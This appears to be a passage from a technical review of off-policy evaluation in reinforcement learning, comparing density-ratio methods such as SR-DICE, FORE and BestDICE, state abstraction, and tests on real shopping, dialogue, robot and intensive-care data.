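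Low errors on 1,000 rewards do not guarantee that the estimated ratio is accurate for individual records. In the hard setting, the behaviour policy's noise is twice as wide as the target policy's in each action dimension. At the target policy's most likely action, the ratio of the action probabilities alone is $2^{17}/0.8$, or about 160,000, for the humanoid's 17-dimensional actions, if that action is not at the limit of the allowed range. For Hopper's three-dimensional actions it is 10. A linear function of 256 features is unlikely to reproduce a peak as high as the humanoid's, and it can also go negative. With an exact $\psi$, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\phi$ is guaranteed only to be the least-squares fit to the true ratio that these features allow. Smoothing out the peak may help value estimation, because the exact ratio would put most of the weight on very few records.

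The test also lacks an obvious baseline, which is to set the ratio to 1 everywhere. This baseline might do reasonably well because the data come from a noisy copy of the target policy. Without it, it is hard to judge how good an error of 6 per cent is.

### Failures without high dimension

The paper's smallest experiment gives the clearest evidence of an optimisation problem. An agent walks at random along a chain of five states, and the data contain all ten state-action pairs equally often. The walk spends almost equal time in every state, so the true ratios are all close to 1. Although coverage is perfect and the problem is low-dimensional, SR-DICE learns much faster than the other two methods when all three use small neural networks, and GradientDICE is still improving after 50,000 training steps.

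Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the slow learning to updates that resemble residual learning, an older technique in which the network adjusts its outputs at both ends of a transition at once. However, DualDICE eventually becomes more accurate than SR-DICE when the five states share only three features and SR-DICE has to use these as they are, because SR-DICE's convex last step helps little if the features cannot express the ratio.

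On HalfCheetah, they also use the same deterministic policy as both behaviour and target. The true ratio is still not quite 1, because all 1,000 steps of an episode have equal weight in the data while discounting gives more weight to the early ones, but it cannot exceed about 10. DualDICE and GradientDICE do surprisingly badly even here, which neither poor coverage nor an extreme ratio can explain.

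An extra hidden layer makes both older methods, DualDICE and GradientDICE, slightly worse on HalfCheetah, so they do not simply need larger networks. Linear functions of the learned successor representation improve DualDICE significantly but make GradientDICE much worse. The DualDICE result suggests that part of SR-DICE's advantage comes from what it learns about the dynamics before estimating any ratio, and not only from the convex loss.

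### Averaging products by regression

*AVG-DICE* (Che, Chan and colleagues, 2025) avoids both the saddle point and the successor representation by using a fact from Liu and colleagues, that the density ratio is an average of product weights. For each recorded state, AVG-DICE computes the discounted product of the action ratios that led there, $\gamma^t\rho_{0:t-1}$. A network then learns to predict this number from the state by least squares. Multiplying the prediction by $1-\gamma$ and by the average episode length gives the ratio over states. The only remnant of a saddle point is a single auxiliary number that keeps the ratios averaging 1.

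AVG-DICE needs whole trajectories and known action probabilities, which the DICE methods were meant to do without. Its regression targets also reintroduce the curse of horizon. In the continuous tasks, the behaviour policy has twice the variance of the target policy. With Walker's six-dimensional actions and a discount factor of 0.95, the mean squared target grows by a factor of $0.95^2\times(4/3)^3\approx2.14$ at each step and reaches about 4 million after 20 steps. Regression can average out this noise only if many recorded trajectories pass through similar states.

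AVG-DICE had the lowest error on most of the classic control and MuJoCo tasks, and was competitive on Hopper and Cartpole. The main datasets had only 4,000 transitions, in trajectories of 100 steps. Che and colleagues chose the settings of AVG-DICE that gave the lowest true error and used published settings for its competitors, so some of the advantage comes from tuning. When they changed the discount factor on Walker without retuning, AVG-DICE fell behind both deep TD and SR-DICE.

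Their results for the older methods are probably more useful. In a comparison that included BestDICE, most of these methods did worse than deep TD, and only SR-DICE was comparable. These results agree with the earlier findings of Fujimoto and colleagues, even though a different group ran the experiments and used other target policies.

### Fitting the ratio in rounds

Fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation (FORE), which van der Laan and Kallus published in July 2026, resembles FQE run in the opposite direction. It starts with a ratio of 1 everywhere. Each round moves the reweighted data one step forward under the target policy, mixes in the starting states with weight $1-\gamma$, and fits a new ratio to the result. The fitted function is the logarithm of the ratio, $h$:

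$$h_{k+1}=\arg\min_h\;\log\mathbb{E}_D\big[e^{h(s,a)}\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_0\big[h(s_0,a_0)\big]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[w_k(s,a)\,h(s',a')\big]$$

The new ratio $w_{k+1}$ is $e^{h_{k+1}}$, rescaled to average 1 over the data. The objective is convex in $h$, and any learner that can minimise it can be used, including boosted decision trees. Because the ratio is an exponential, it cannot become negative, and the network no longer has to output large numbers to represent large ratios.

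FORE does not need a critic class that can detect the errors of every candidate ratio. Because the update and the fit both measure error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the class of ratios also does not need to contain the result of every intermediate update, a condition that is the counterpart of Bellman completeness. With unlimited data and a class that contains the true ratio, each round, including the fit, multiplies the remaining divergence by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, halving the divergence takes at most 69 rounds. If the class can only approximate the true ratio, the bound gains a term proportional to the approximation error divided by $1-\gamma$.

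The guarantee for finite data still depends on dimension. If the log-ratio has $s$ bounded derivatives in $d$ dimensions, the leading statistical term shrinks as $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. This result requires $s>d/2$, or about 197 derivatives for the humanoid with its 376-dimensional states and 17-dimensional actions. This rate does not apply to a log-ratio that is linear in a modest number of known features, but the bound also contains a factor that can grow like a power of $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the log-ratio's largest deviation from its average. In the earlier 67-dimensional Gaussian example, the log-ratio at a typical state of the target policy is 16.75 from its average, so $e^{2R}$ is at least $3.5\times10^{14}$. Removing the opposing critic makes the optimisation easier but does not reduce the statistical problem of extreme ratios.

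FORE also has a version for incomplete coverage. A classifier learns which state-action pairs the data cover, and the method stops the target policy's run at the first uncovered pair. The occupancy accumulated before stopping shows how much is missing. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the covered part contributes 0.6 per step and 10 per cent of the occupancy is missing, the full value must lie between 0.6 and 0.7. This interval is only as reliable as the classifier and the fitted ratio. In simulations with 10,000 records and incomplete coverage, the median error in the density ratio for the stopped run was 0.032, against 1.154 for ordinary FORE. A large gap was to be expected, because ordinary FORE is not designed to estimate that ratio.

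The tests of the main algorithm are small. One has seven states, and there FORE converges to the true ratios while a linear version of FQE more than doubles its error every round. The other has a single number for the state and another for the action. These are the errors in the policy value with 10,000 records:

| Method | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| FORE, reweighting rewards | 0.428 |
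| Minimax weight learning | 0.319 |
| DualDICE | 0.543 |
| Linear FQE | 41,800 |
| Linear FQE weighted by the FORE ratio | 0.052 |

FORE has the most accurate ratio, but here too that does not give it the most accurate policy value. Minimax weight learning, the ratio method of Uehara and colleagues, gives a better one. The ratio is more valuable as a weight for FQE, where it turns a useless estimate into a good one. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* uses FORE in this way and fits the ratio and the value function on separate records.

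The experiment favours all three ratio methods because one of the three features in their shared class is the true log-ratio. Nobody could supply that feature on a real problem, and much of the difficulty of a large state space is in finding a substitute for it. Van der Laan and Kallus warn that in high-dimensional continuous spaces the ratio may be at least as hard to estimate as the value function, and none of their experiments tests FORE on a high-dimensional state.

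## Experiments that shrink the state before learning the ratio

Unlike SR-DICE and FORE, which change how an estimator learns the ratio, some experiments keep the estimator the same and remove part of the state. If the estimates improve on the same data, the removed dimensions must have caused some of the error.

Pavse and Hanna (2023), in *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction*, motivate shrinking the state with AntUMaze, where a four-legged robot must walk from one end of a U-shaped maze to the other. BestDICE did badly on similar mazes in DOPE. The state has 29 numbers, including the robot's position, limb angles and torso orientation, but the reward depends only on the two that give its position. Two policies will hardly ever put the limbs in the same configuration, but any policy that reaches the goal must follow roughly the same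 path. A density ratio over all 29 numbers therefore reflects every difference in gait, while a ratio over positions mostly reflects how long each policy spends in each part of the maze.

### Merging equivalent states

The general technique is state abstraction, in which a function $\phi$ assigns every state to a group and the estimator treats each group as a single state. Pavse and Hanna illustrate it with a small problem called TwoPath, in which two equivalent states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, lie on different paths. For one of the actions, the density ratio is close to 0 in $s_1$ and close to 100 in $s_2$, but merging the two states gives a ratio of 1.

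Ratios of this size arise if, for example, the behaviour policy nearly always takes one path and the target policy nearly always takes the other:

| | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Share under the target policy | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Density ratio | 0.01 | 99 | 1 |

The mean squared ratio is 98 before the merge and 1 after it. Suppose both states give a reward of 1 and the log has 100 independent records. The merged estimate is then always the correct value of 1 per step, but $s_2$ is missing from 37 per cent of such logs, and in those logs reweighting without the merge gives 0.01.

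In general, the merged ratio for a group $z$ is the average of the ratios it replaces, weighted by their frequency in the data:

$$w^{\phi}(z,a)=\frac{\sum_{s\in z}d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\sum_{s\in z}d^{D}(s,a)}=\mathbb{E}_D\big[w(s,a)\mid\phi(s)=z,\,a\big]$$

Pavse and Hanna prove by induction that merging never raises the ratio's variance. The law of total variance gives the same result and shows how large the reduction is:

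$$\operatorname{Var}(w)=\operatorname{Var}(w^{\phi})+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}(w\mid\phi(s),a)\big]$$

The last term is the average variance within groups. It is zero, which makes the two variances equal, if $\phi$ merges no states or merges only states that have the same ratio for each action. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of averaging to get from trajectory weights to density ratios, and merging states averages those ratios again within each group.

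If the merged states have equal rewards and the records are independent, merging cannot increase the variance of the value estimate either. When the records are successive steps of one trajectory, the variance also depends on the covariance between reweighted rewards at different steps. These results all assume that the true ratios are known.

### When merging is safe

Merging states can remove all the variance and still make the estimate badly wrong. In the earlier two-state example, where only the second state gives a reward, merging both states makes the ratio 1 everywhere, so the estimate is the raw average reward of 0.2 per step instead of 0.7. Pavse and Hanna give three conditions that rule out such errors.

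Merged states must give the same reward for the same action. This condition would be enough if the true ratio over merged states were known, because reweighting by that ratio gives an unbiased estimate.

An estimator can learn the ratio from logged transitions only if merged states also have the same probability of moving to each group, for every action. Suppose a robot starts in a hall and goes into a left or a right room. Neither room gives a reward, but the left one leads to a reward of 1 and the right one to an empty yard. The behaviour policy goes left 90 per cent of the time and the target policy 10 per cent, so the target policy's undiscounted value is 0.1.

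Merging the rooms satisfies the condition on rewards, but in the merged log both choices in the hall lead to the same room, and that room leads to the prize 90 per cent of the time. An estimator that learns from this log assigns the prize a ratio of 1 instead of the true 1/9, and estimates the target policy's value as 0.9. More data would not correct the error, because the log mixes the two rooms in the behaviour policy's proportions.

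Finally, the target policy must choose actions with the same probabilities in every state of a group. The flow condition uses the target policy's probabilities for the next action, which for a group are averages over its states, weighted by how often the target policy visits each one. These weights are unknown, but they don't affect the average if the probabilities are the same in every state.

These conditions are hard to check. An evaluator can check the condition on rewards if the reward formula is known, and Pavse and Hanna used the formula to choose which parts of the state to keep. The condition on transitions covers every action in every merged state, including actions missing from the log, and the same state rarely occurs twice in a continuous space. An evaluator can check the condition on actions by querying the target policy, but the condition will usually fail for a robot whose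 motor commands depend on its joint angles.

The three conditions are stronger than necessary for estimating the policy value. By the error identity, a merged ratio gives the exact policy value if it meets the flow condition for every function of the merged state and the action, and $Q^\pi$ is one of those functions. The three conditions guarantee that $Q^\pi$ is such a function, but it can be one without them. In AntUMaze this may hold approximately, since the robot's future reward depends mainly on its position, though it fails when the robot has fallen on its back.

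Merging also changes what the data have to cover. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, study a value method that assumes $Q^\pi$ is linear in given features, with merged states as a special case. The main term of their error bound includes a coverage measure but no separate factor for the number of features. They compute coverage under the compressed dynamics that the features imply, so the same dataset can cover one description of the state well and another badly.

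### BestDICE with full and reduced states

AbstractBestDICE is BestDICE with $\phi(s)$ in place of $s$. On TwoPath, where all three conditions hold, it learned the merged ratios accurately from 300 trajectories of 100 steps. It generally failed to find the true ratios in variants that broke the transition condition, the action condition, or both.

The larger tests use four simulated robots, including Reacher, an arm that must move to a target; Pusher, an arm that must push an object to a goal; and Walker2D, a two-legged body that must move as far as possible from its starting point.

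| Task | Numbers in the full state | Numbers in the reduced state | What the reduced state keeps | Steps per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 11 | 4 | Vector from arm to goal, angular velocities | 200 |
| Walker2D | 18 | 3 | Horizontal and vertical position, angle of the top of the body | 500 |
| Pusher | 23 | 6 | Vectors from object to arm and from object to goal | 300 |
| AntUMaze | 29 | 2 | Position | 500 |

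Only the condition on rewards holds in these tasks, and Pavse and Hanna had to change two reward functions to satisfy it. They made Walker2D reward the distance from the start instead of the distance covered in each step, and they based AntUMaze's reward on the position before the move instead of after it.

For AntUMaze, the target policy is the last of ten snapshots from one of DOPE's training runs, and the behaviour policy is the fifth. In the other tasks, both policies are the same trained policy with added noise, whose standard deviation is 0.1 for the target policy and 0.5 for the behaviour policy. The discount factor is 0.995.

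The error measure is the squared error divided by the squared gap between the true value and the average reward in the data. A method that scores 1 is therefore no more accurate than simply reporting that average. Pavse and Hanna repeated each test 15 times with different numbers of trajectories, and AbstractBestDICE had a lower error than BestDICE for a given amount of data. They tried five learning rates for each method and reported the lowest true error, which makes both methods look better than they would in practice.

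A separate test, more relevant to practice, measured sensitivity to the learning rate. On AntUMaze with only five trajectories (2,500 steps), BestDICE's error varied more across the five learning rates than AbstractBestDICE's. Results on the other tasks were generally similar, and AbstractBestDICE could also be more stable during training.

Shrinking the state too far can make estimates worse. On Reacher, Pavse and Hanna also tried keeping only the distance between arm and goal (one number) or only the vector between them (which they give as three numbers). Both versions satisfy the condition on rewards, but both were unreliable and could need more data than the full state. Pavse and Hanna suggest that the network could not tell the reduced states apart and gave them all similar ratios. It probably also matters that both versions leave out the angular velocities. An arm swinging towards the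 goal can be at the same distance from it as an arm swinging away, but the two will move through different states afterwards. The successful version has four numbers, only one more than the vector alone, so which information the state keeps matters more than how many numbers it has.

Shrinking the state also does not shrink the action, so some of the difficulty remains however small the state becomes. In Pusher, for example, actions have seven dimensions. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the target policy and 0.5 in the behavior policy, the ratio of action probabilities has a mean square of about 7,400 in any single state, ignoring limits on the actions.

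### Learning what to keep

Pavse and Hanna chose every reduced state by hand, using the reward formula. On a real problem, an evaluator would have to learn the reduced state from the data. SR-DICE's features would not work for this because they are trained to reconstruct the whole next state, including irrelevant detail.

*State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Pavse and Hanna, 2023) proposes a learned version called ROPE. It defines a distance between two state-action pairs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, as the difference in their immediate rewards plus the discounted expected distance between the pairs that follow under the target policy:

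$$\delta(x_1,x_2)=|r(x_1)-r(x_2)|+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(x_1',x_2')\big]$$

The idea comes from bisimulation, which treats states as equivalent if they have the same rewards and lead to equivalent states with the same probabilities. In the earlier example, the two rooms both give zero reward, but one leads to a reward of 1 and the other to 0. At $\gamma=0.99$ their distance is 0.99, so ROPE distinguishes them. Two state-action pairs never differ in $Q^\pi$ by more than their distance. A network learns features that reproduce these distances, and FQE takes those features as input.

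The errors below come from datasets of a million transitions for three simulated bodies. Each error is a fraction of the gap in value between the target policy and a random policy. Half of the mixed data comes from the target policy.

| Body | Method | Random data | Mediocre data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | FQE | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| | FQE with ROPE | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
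| Walker2D | FQE | diverged | diverged | diverged |
| | FQE with ROPE | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | FQE | diverged | diverged | diverged |
| | FQE with ROPE | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

ROPE helps on eight of the nine datasets, though part of its advantage comes from a weak baseline. Clipping FQE's targets to the range of possible values also kept FQE from diverging, although training remained very unstable. ROPE does worst on random data, where rewards vary little, so most distances are close to zero and the network may give nearly all pairs the same features.

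A successor, KROPE, replaces the distance with a similarity score. Pavse, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations* that KROPE's ideal features satisfy Bellman completeness, and report better stability and accuracy on 10 of 13 datasets. *Primal-Dual Spectral Representation for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) instead relies on transition probabilities that factor into a short list of features of the current state-action pair and of the next state.

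States in the same group do not need matching transitions if the evaluator reweights the transitions. *Abstract Reward Processes* (Chaudhari, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) sorts states into groups and counts the moves between groups, weighting each move by the product of action ratios up to that point. The weighted counts define a small chain with rewards, and solving it gives an estimate of the policy's value. The paper proves that this estimate converges to the correct value for any grouping. In the example with the merged rooms, visits that lead to the prize get a weight of 1/9 and those that lead to the yard get a weight of 9. The estimated chance of reaching the prize becomes 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, which is correct.

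The drawback is that the estimate again depends on products of ratios, which require known action probabilities. Chaudhari and colleagues limit the variance by keeping only the last few ratios, but this can reintroduce bias. In the example, keeping only the latest ratio would leave out the choice made in the hall and return the estimate to 0.9.

The experiments grouped states with simple $k$-means clustering. The best settings reduced Cartpole to 32 groups, a sepsis simulator from 747 states to 16, and a small version of the game Asterix from 400 to 8. The best setting beat every baseline in all 12 combinations of task and data size, while the median setting, which is the more realistic guide, did so in 7. The experiments left out the density-ratio method of Liu and colleagues because its estimates were unstable in these undiscounted tasks.

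van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave the state alone and simplify the ratio after fitting it. Their method adjusts the sizes of the fitted ratios but never reverses their order, so that the result meets the flow condition for test functions that depend only on the adjusted ratio. This avoids choosing which variables to keep, but it can't repair a ratio that puts states in the wrong order.

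### Irrelevant detail and dimension

BestDICE and AbstractBestDICE are compared using the same records, policies and objective. The improvement therefore supports a more specific explanation than high dimensionality, namely that state details with little bearing on the policy's value can inflate the ratio and make it harder to estimate. Suppose the value in the earlier Gaussian example, with 67 coordinates each shifted by 0.5, depends on only two of them. Dropping the other 65 lowers the mean squared ratio from 19 million to 1.65.

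A network might also learn the ratio more easily because it has two inputs instead of 67. The AntUMaze experiment removes both the differences in gait and 27 of the network's inputs, so it can't separate these effects. A better test would add variables that behave identically under both policies, which would leave the true ratio unchanged.

Hao, Hu and colleagues (2024) report a similar experiment with FQE in *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States*. They added 296 irrelevant variables to Cartpole and 292 to a simulated moon landing, bringing each state to 300 variables, and compared several ways of compressing them. Their method alternates between two kinds of compression. One keeps what is needed to predict rewards and the next compressed state. The other works backwards in time and keeps what is needed to predict the behaviour policy's probabilities and the preceding state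 and action. The method also stores the target policy's action probabilities in the compressed state, so the condition on actions holds by construction.

FQE did worse on the full state than on any of the compressed versions. Hao and colleagues' method had the lowest error in most cases on both tasks and on one of two Atari games, while Chaudhari and colleagues' method was best on the other game and worst everywhere else. The comparison does not include runs on the original four- and eight-number states, so it does not show how much of the error came from the added variables.

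Irrelevant variables can therefore hurt value methods too. Pavse and Hanna did not test FQE on their reduced states, so it is unclear whether density ratios benefit more from a smaller state than value functions do. Irrelevant variables also can't explain why BestDICE ranked policies no better than chance on DOPE's Cartpole task, where the state has only five variables, all relevant.

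## Tests on data from real systems

In a simulator, finding a policy's true value takes only computing time. Real logs don't include this value, and they contain problems that simulators usually leave out. An unrecorded factor may have influenced both the action and the outcome. Customers' tastes or a hospital's routines may have changed since the data were logged. The old policy may never have taken some of the actions that the new one prefers. A simulated benchmark has these problems only if its designers build them in, so a good score on DOPE doesn't show that an estimator can handle them. Testing an estimator on real data requires another source of true values, which differs by field.

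### Two policies on one shopping site

In *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) released the logs of an experiment that ran two policies at once and measured both on ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest online fashion shop. For seven days in late November 2019, the site randomly chose one of the two policies to pick the items each time it showed recommendations to a visitor. One policy picked items uniformly at random. The other, Bernoulli Thompson sampling, favours items with high click rates but still tries the rest. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

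| | All items | Men's | Women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items to choose from | 80 | 34 | 46 |
| Numbers describing the context | 84 | 38 | 50 |
| Records from the random policy | 1.37 million | 0.45 million | 0.86 million |
| Records from Thompson sampling | 12.17 million | 4.08 million | 7.77 million |
| Click rate, random policy | 0.35 per cent | 0.51 per cent | 0.48 per cent |
| Click rate, Thompson sampling | 0.50 per cent | 0.67 per cent | 0.64 per cent |

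The test uses one policy's log to estimate the other policy's click rate, then compares the estimate with the measured rate. Saito and colleagues repeat this on 200 random resamples of the log. Because no decision affects later ones, the estimators are simpler than their sequential versions. IS needs one action ratio per record, and a model that predicts clicks replaces FQE. The log also includes the action probabilities, so the test does not require cloning the behaviour policy.

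These are the root mean squared errors for the random policy's click rate, estimated from 300,000 Thompson sampling records, as percentages of the measured rate:

| | All items | Men's | Women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Weighted IS | 14 | 13 | 17 |
| Reward model | 29 | 15 | 17 |
| Doubly robust | 14 | 12 | 17 |
| Doubly robust with shrunken weights | 9 | 9 | 12 |

The last method replaces each weight $\rho$ with $\lambda\rho/(\rho^2+\lambda)$. At $\lambda=1{,}000$, weights of 10 and 100 both become 9.1, and no weight can exceed 15.8. On the all-items data, this method's error is about a fifth of the real difference between the two policies, usually small enough to tell which is better. The reward model's error is about two thirds of that difference.

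The result depends on $\lambda$ and on the amount of data. In a separate comparison on the all-items data, the automatic tuning rule set $\lambda=10{,}000$, which gave an error 32 per cent higher than with the best value tried. With only 10,000 records, which contain fewer than 100 clicks, the reward model becomes the most accurate method for men's and women's items, but its errors are still well above the difference between the policies.

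This experiment involved real customers but avoided most of the usual problems with real logs. Both policies ran in the same week, which removes drift between them, and both could show every item in the dataset. Random assignment gave them the same mix of visitors. The density ratio therefore reduces to the ratio of action probabilities, whether the context has 38 or 84 dimensions. In this setup, a recommendation doesn't affect the next context, so the dataset gives no evidence about ratios over future states.

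It also has only two policies, too few to test ranking. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) tests ranking on KuaiRec, a fully observed recommendation dataset, using a simulated behaviour policy that picks several items at a time. With 1,000 logged lists of four items, the best estimator had a rank correlation of 0.42, compared with −0.53 for plain IS, and found the best policy 28 per cent of the time.

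### How the settings change the winner

Most comparisons test each estimator with one choice of settings, which may happen to suit it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, Saito, Udagawa and colleagues (2021) instead ran each estimator 500 times on the all-items data. For each run, they resampled the log and redrew the policy to evaluate. For estimators that need a reward model, they also varied the type of model and how the data was split for training. They used the automatic rule to tune parameters such as $\lambda$.

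They then applied the same procedure to a coupon experiment from September 2020, in which an e-commerce platform randomly assigned 39,687 users to three policies. Each policy chose among four coupons, and the outcome was either whether the user consumed any content in the following week or how much revenue the user brought in. They used the logs of two policies to estimate the value of the third.

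The table gives mean squared errors as multiples of the lowest error in each column:

| | Shop, 30,000 records | Shop, 300,000 records | Coupons, consumption | Coupons, revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 1.00 | 10.77 | 8.70 | 1.29 |
| IS with a cap on the weights | 1.02 | 1.00 | 29.45 | 19.00 |
| Weighted IS | 1.02 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Doubly robust with a cap | 1.04 | 2.48 | 8.16 | 1.44 |
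| Doubly robust with shrunken weights | 1.02 | 3.28 | 8.16 | 1.43 |

The doubly robust method with shrunken weights performed best in the original test at 300,000 records. In this test, which uses the same shop's data and the same number of records, its squared error is more than three times that of capped IS. This is probably because the method is now run with many different reward models, some of them poor, while IS uses none. But capped IS is by far the worst method on the coupon data. Saito and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset and to policies that nearly always chose the same coupon in a given context.

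Methods with similar average errors can also differ in risk. At 30,000 records the mean errors are within 4 per cent of each other, but in the worst 30 per cent of runs the other methods have squared errors 19 to 27 per cent higher than the reward model's. Weighted IS is the only method that stays close to the best in every column. It also has no settings to choose when the action probabilities are known.

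### Density ratios on conversations

Dialogue researchers can measure an agent's true value directly, but expensively, by having people talk to it and rate it. *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2021) used such ratings to test ENIGMA, an estimator based on the same DICE objective as BestDICE. The state is the whole conversation so far, the action is the agent's next reply, and the only reward is the rating at the end. ENIGMA pads all conversations to equal length and joins the end of each to the start of a new one, because DICE methods assume a process that never stops.

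In the first test, 20 people each held five conversations with each of 24 agents that sold flight tickets. ENIGMA estimated every agent's score from the conversations of the other 23. In the second, it evaluated 29 chit-chat agents in the same way, against ten kinds of human rating. These are average correlations with the human scores:

| | Pearson | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Flight booking, ENIGMA | 0.96 | 0.94 |
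| Flight booking, simulated customer | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Chit-chat, ENIGMA | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Chit-chat, ENIGMA with a tenth of the data | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Chit-chat, ENIGMA without data from similar agents | 0.65 | 0.52 |

These are the best results for a DICE method on real data, and a ratio stuck at 1 cannot explain them. In the flight test, such a ratio would make each agent's estimated score equal the average score of the other 23. That average is lower for better agents, so the estimates would have a correlation of −1 with the true scores.

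ENIGMA, however, starts from RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a very large body of text. Jiang and colleagues expect DICE to fall short without this pretraining, because conversations can differ in so many ways that the ratio soon becomes extreme. In a check on two agents, removing the pretraining made the estimates less stable and less accurate. The estimates missed the true scores entirely without a final step that divides by the sum of the ratios. Estimates from a method that learned only a value function stayed at zero, but that method was not FQE.

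Coverage also mattered. Jiang and colleagues deliberately collected conversations from agents similar to the one under evaluation, and the correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.65 when they removed the most similar ones. The results show that density-ratio estimation can work in a huge state space when a good representation already exists and the data come from similar policies. How ENIGMA would now compare with simulated customers remains unclear, since language models imitate people far better than they did in 2021.

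### Real robots and generated video

A robotics team can measure a policy's true success rate by running it on the robot, but each trial takes time and someone has to reset the scene. Recent studies compare these rates with the predictions of world models, learned simulators that generate the camera images a robot would see after each action. The policy chooses actions based on the generated images, and a person or a vision-language model judges from the video whether the task succeeded.

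*ProWorld* (2026) generates several camera views and the robot's joint positions, then feeds both back to the policy. Across three policies and four tasks, its predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.94 with the real success rates. *PlayWorld* (2026), trained on data from a robot's autonomous play, reached a Pearson correlation of 0.88 using 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy.

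The highest correlation, 0.983, comes from an easier test. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports it for six policies with 90 real sessions each. The model predicted the outcome of each session from the first image and the actions the policy had taken. Those actions may have revealed some outcomes, for example when a robot reached again for an object it had dropped. A team deciding whether to run a new policy would not have these recordings.

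The true values are also noisy. For a policy that succeeds half the time, 90 trials give a standard error of about 5 percentage points, 20 trials give 11, and five give 22. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) used only five real trials for each combination of three policies and three tasks. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) avoided new trials by checking five world models against published success rates for three policies on 17 tasks. Three policies are few for a test of ranking, since a random order is correct one time in six.

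*Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes two common measures of agreement. One is the Pearson correlation, and the other penalises each wrongly ordered pair of policies by the difference in their real success rates. Neither detects when a world model overestimates every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) says an evaluator should preserve the ranking, success rates and risks of a set of policies, but its main measure is also a correlation.

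This omission matters because world models tend to overestimate how well policies perform. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* made the tasks look easier than they were. According to *ProWorld*, this can happen when the robot misses an object but the next generated image shows the object in its hand. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured the effect with four policies on three two-armed tasks, though its true values came from a conventional simulator. On the line fitted to the baseline model's predictions, a policy that never succeeds has a predicted success rate of 9 per cent, while one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has a predicted rate of 91 per cent. The overestimate is therefore largest for the worst policies, which a team most needs to reject. DreamTrue's own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

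A good result on some policies may also not hold for a new one. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), another survey, warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits an error in the model.

None of these robot studies reports a test of density ratios, so they show that learned simulators can work on real robots, but not whether they work better than ratios. Reweighting would also have a problem unrelated to dimension. If a robot's log contains only successful demonstrations, every reward in it is 1, and any ratio that averages 1 predicts a success rate of 100 per cent for every policy. A world model can also learn from failed attempts on other tasks or from play without rewards, so it has at least a chance of predicting a failure.

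### When nobody has run the new policy

Medical researchers usually have no true value at all, so studies often report several estimates and look for agreement.

*Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* does this for policies that adjust ventilators every four hours, using records of 10,125 intensive-care stays. The baseline policy sees only structured data such as blood pressure and oxygen levels. Two others also see the clinical notes, with new information separated from repeated text, either after a language model has encoded the notes or sentence by sentence beforehand. These are the estimated gains in policy value over the baseline:

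| Estimator | Separated after encoding | Separated by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| FQE | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Weighted IS | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Model-based | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The 95 per cent intervals for all eight gains exclude zero, and the study bases its conclusions on this agreement. But in the first column the largest estimate is six times the smallest. The intervals come from resampling patients, so they show how much the estimates depend on which patients are in the data but don't measure each method's bias.

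The four estimators share data and assumptions, so their agreement in sign is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. They also use the same patient description as the policy, so adding notes changes both, and part of each gain may come from the change in the estimators. Even a perfect estimate would measure only the chosen reward, which combines improvements in low oxygen levels with penalties for aggressive settings. The study cautions that OPE is not direct evidence of clinical benefit.

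Recommendation has the same problem when nobody runs an experiment. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* evaluates three music recommenders over whole listening sessions. Per-decision importance sampling, a learned model of user feedback and a doubly robust estimator all rank the three in the same order. Their estimates of the top-ranked recommender's return are 1.47, 0.54 and 0.63 respectively. The average logged return is 0.59, so only the learned model implies that this recommender is worse than the old policy.

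One of the other recommenders allows a rough check because it was trained only to predict which track the old system would recommend next, so its average reward should be close to the logged average. IS estimates 1.31, more than twice the logged average, while the other two methods estimate 0.53 and 0.60. The IS estimates are probably far too high, but IS may not be the only cause, since the study had to estimate the behaviour policy and capped the weights at 10.

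### A simulator made from patient records

A compromise is to build a simulator from medical records. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) does this for sepsis treatment in intensive care, using a finite table of patient states and treatments. The exact value of any policy can be computed for the simulator, but not for real patients, and Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the results to guide medical practice. Any factor missing from the records is also missing from the simulator, so it can't bias an estimator there as it could in a hospital.

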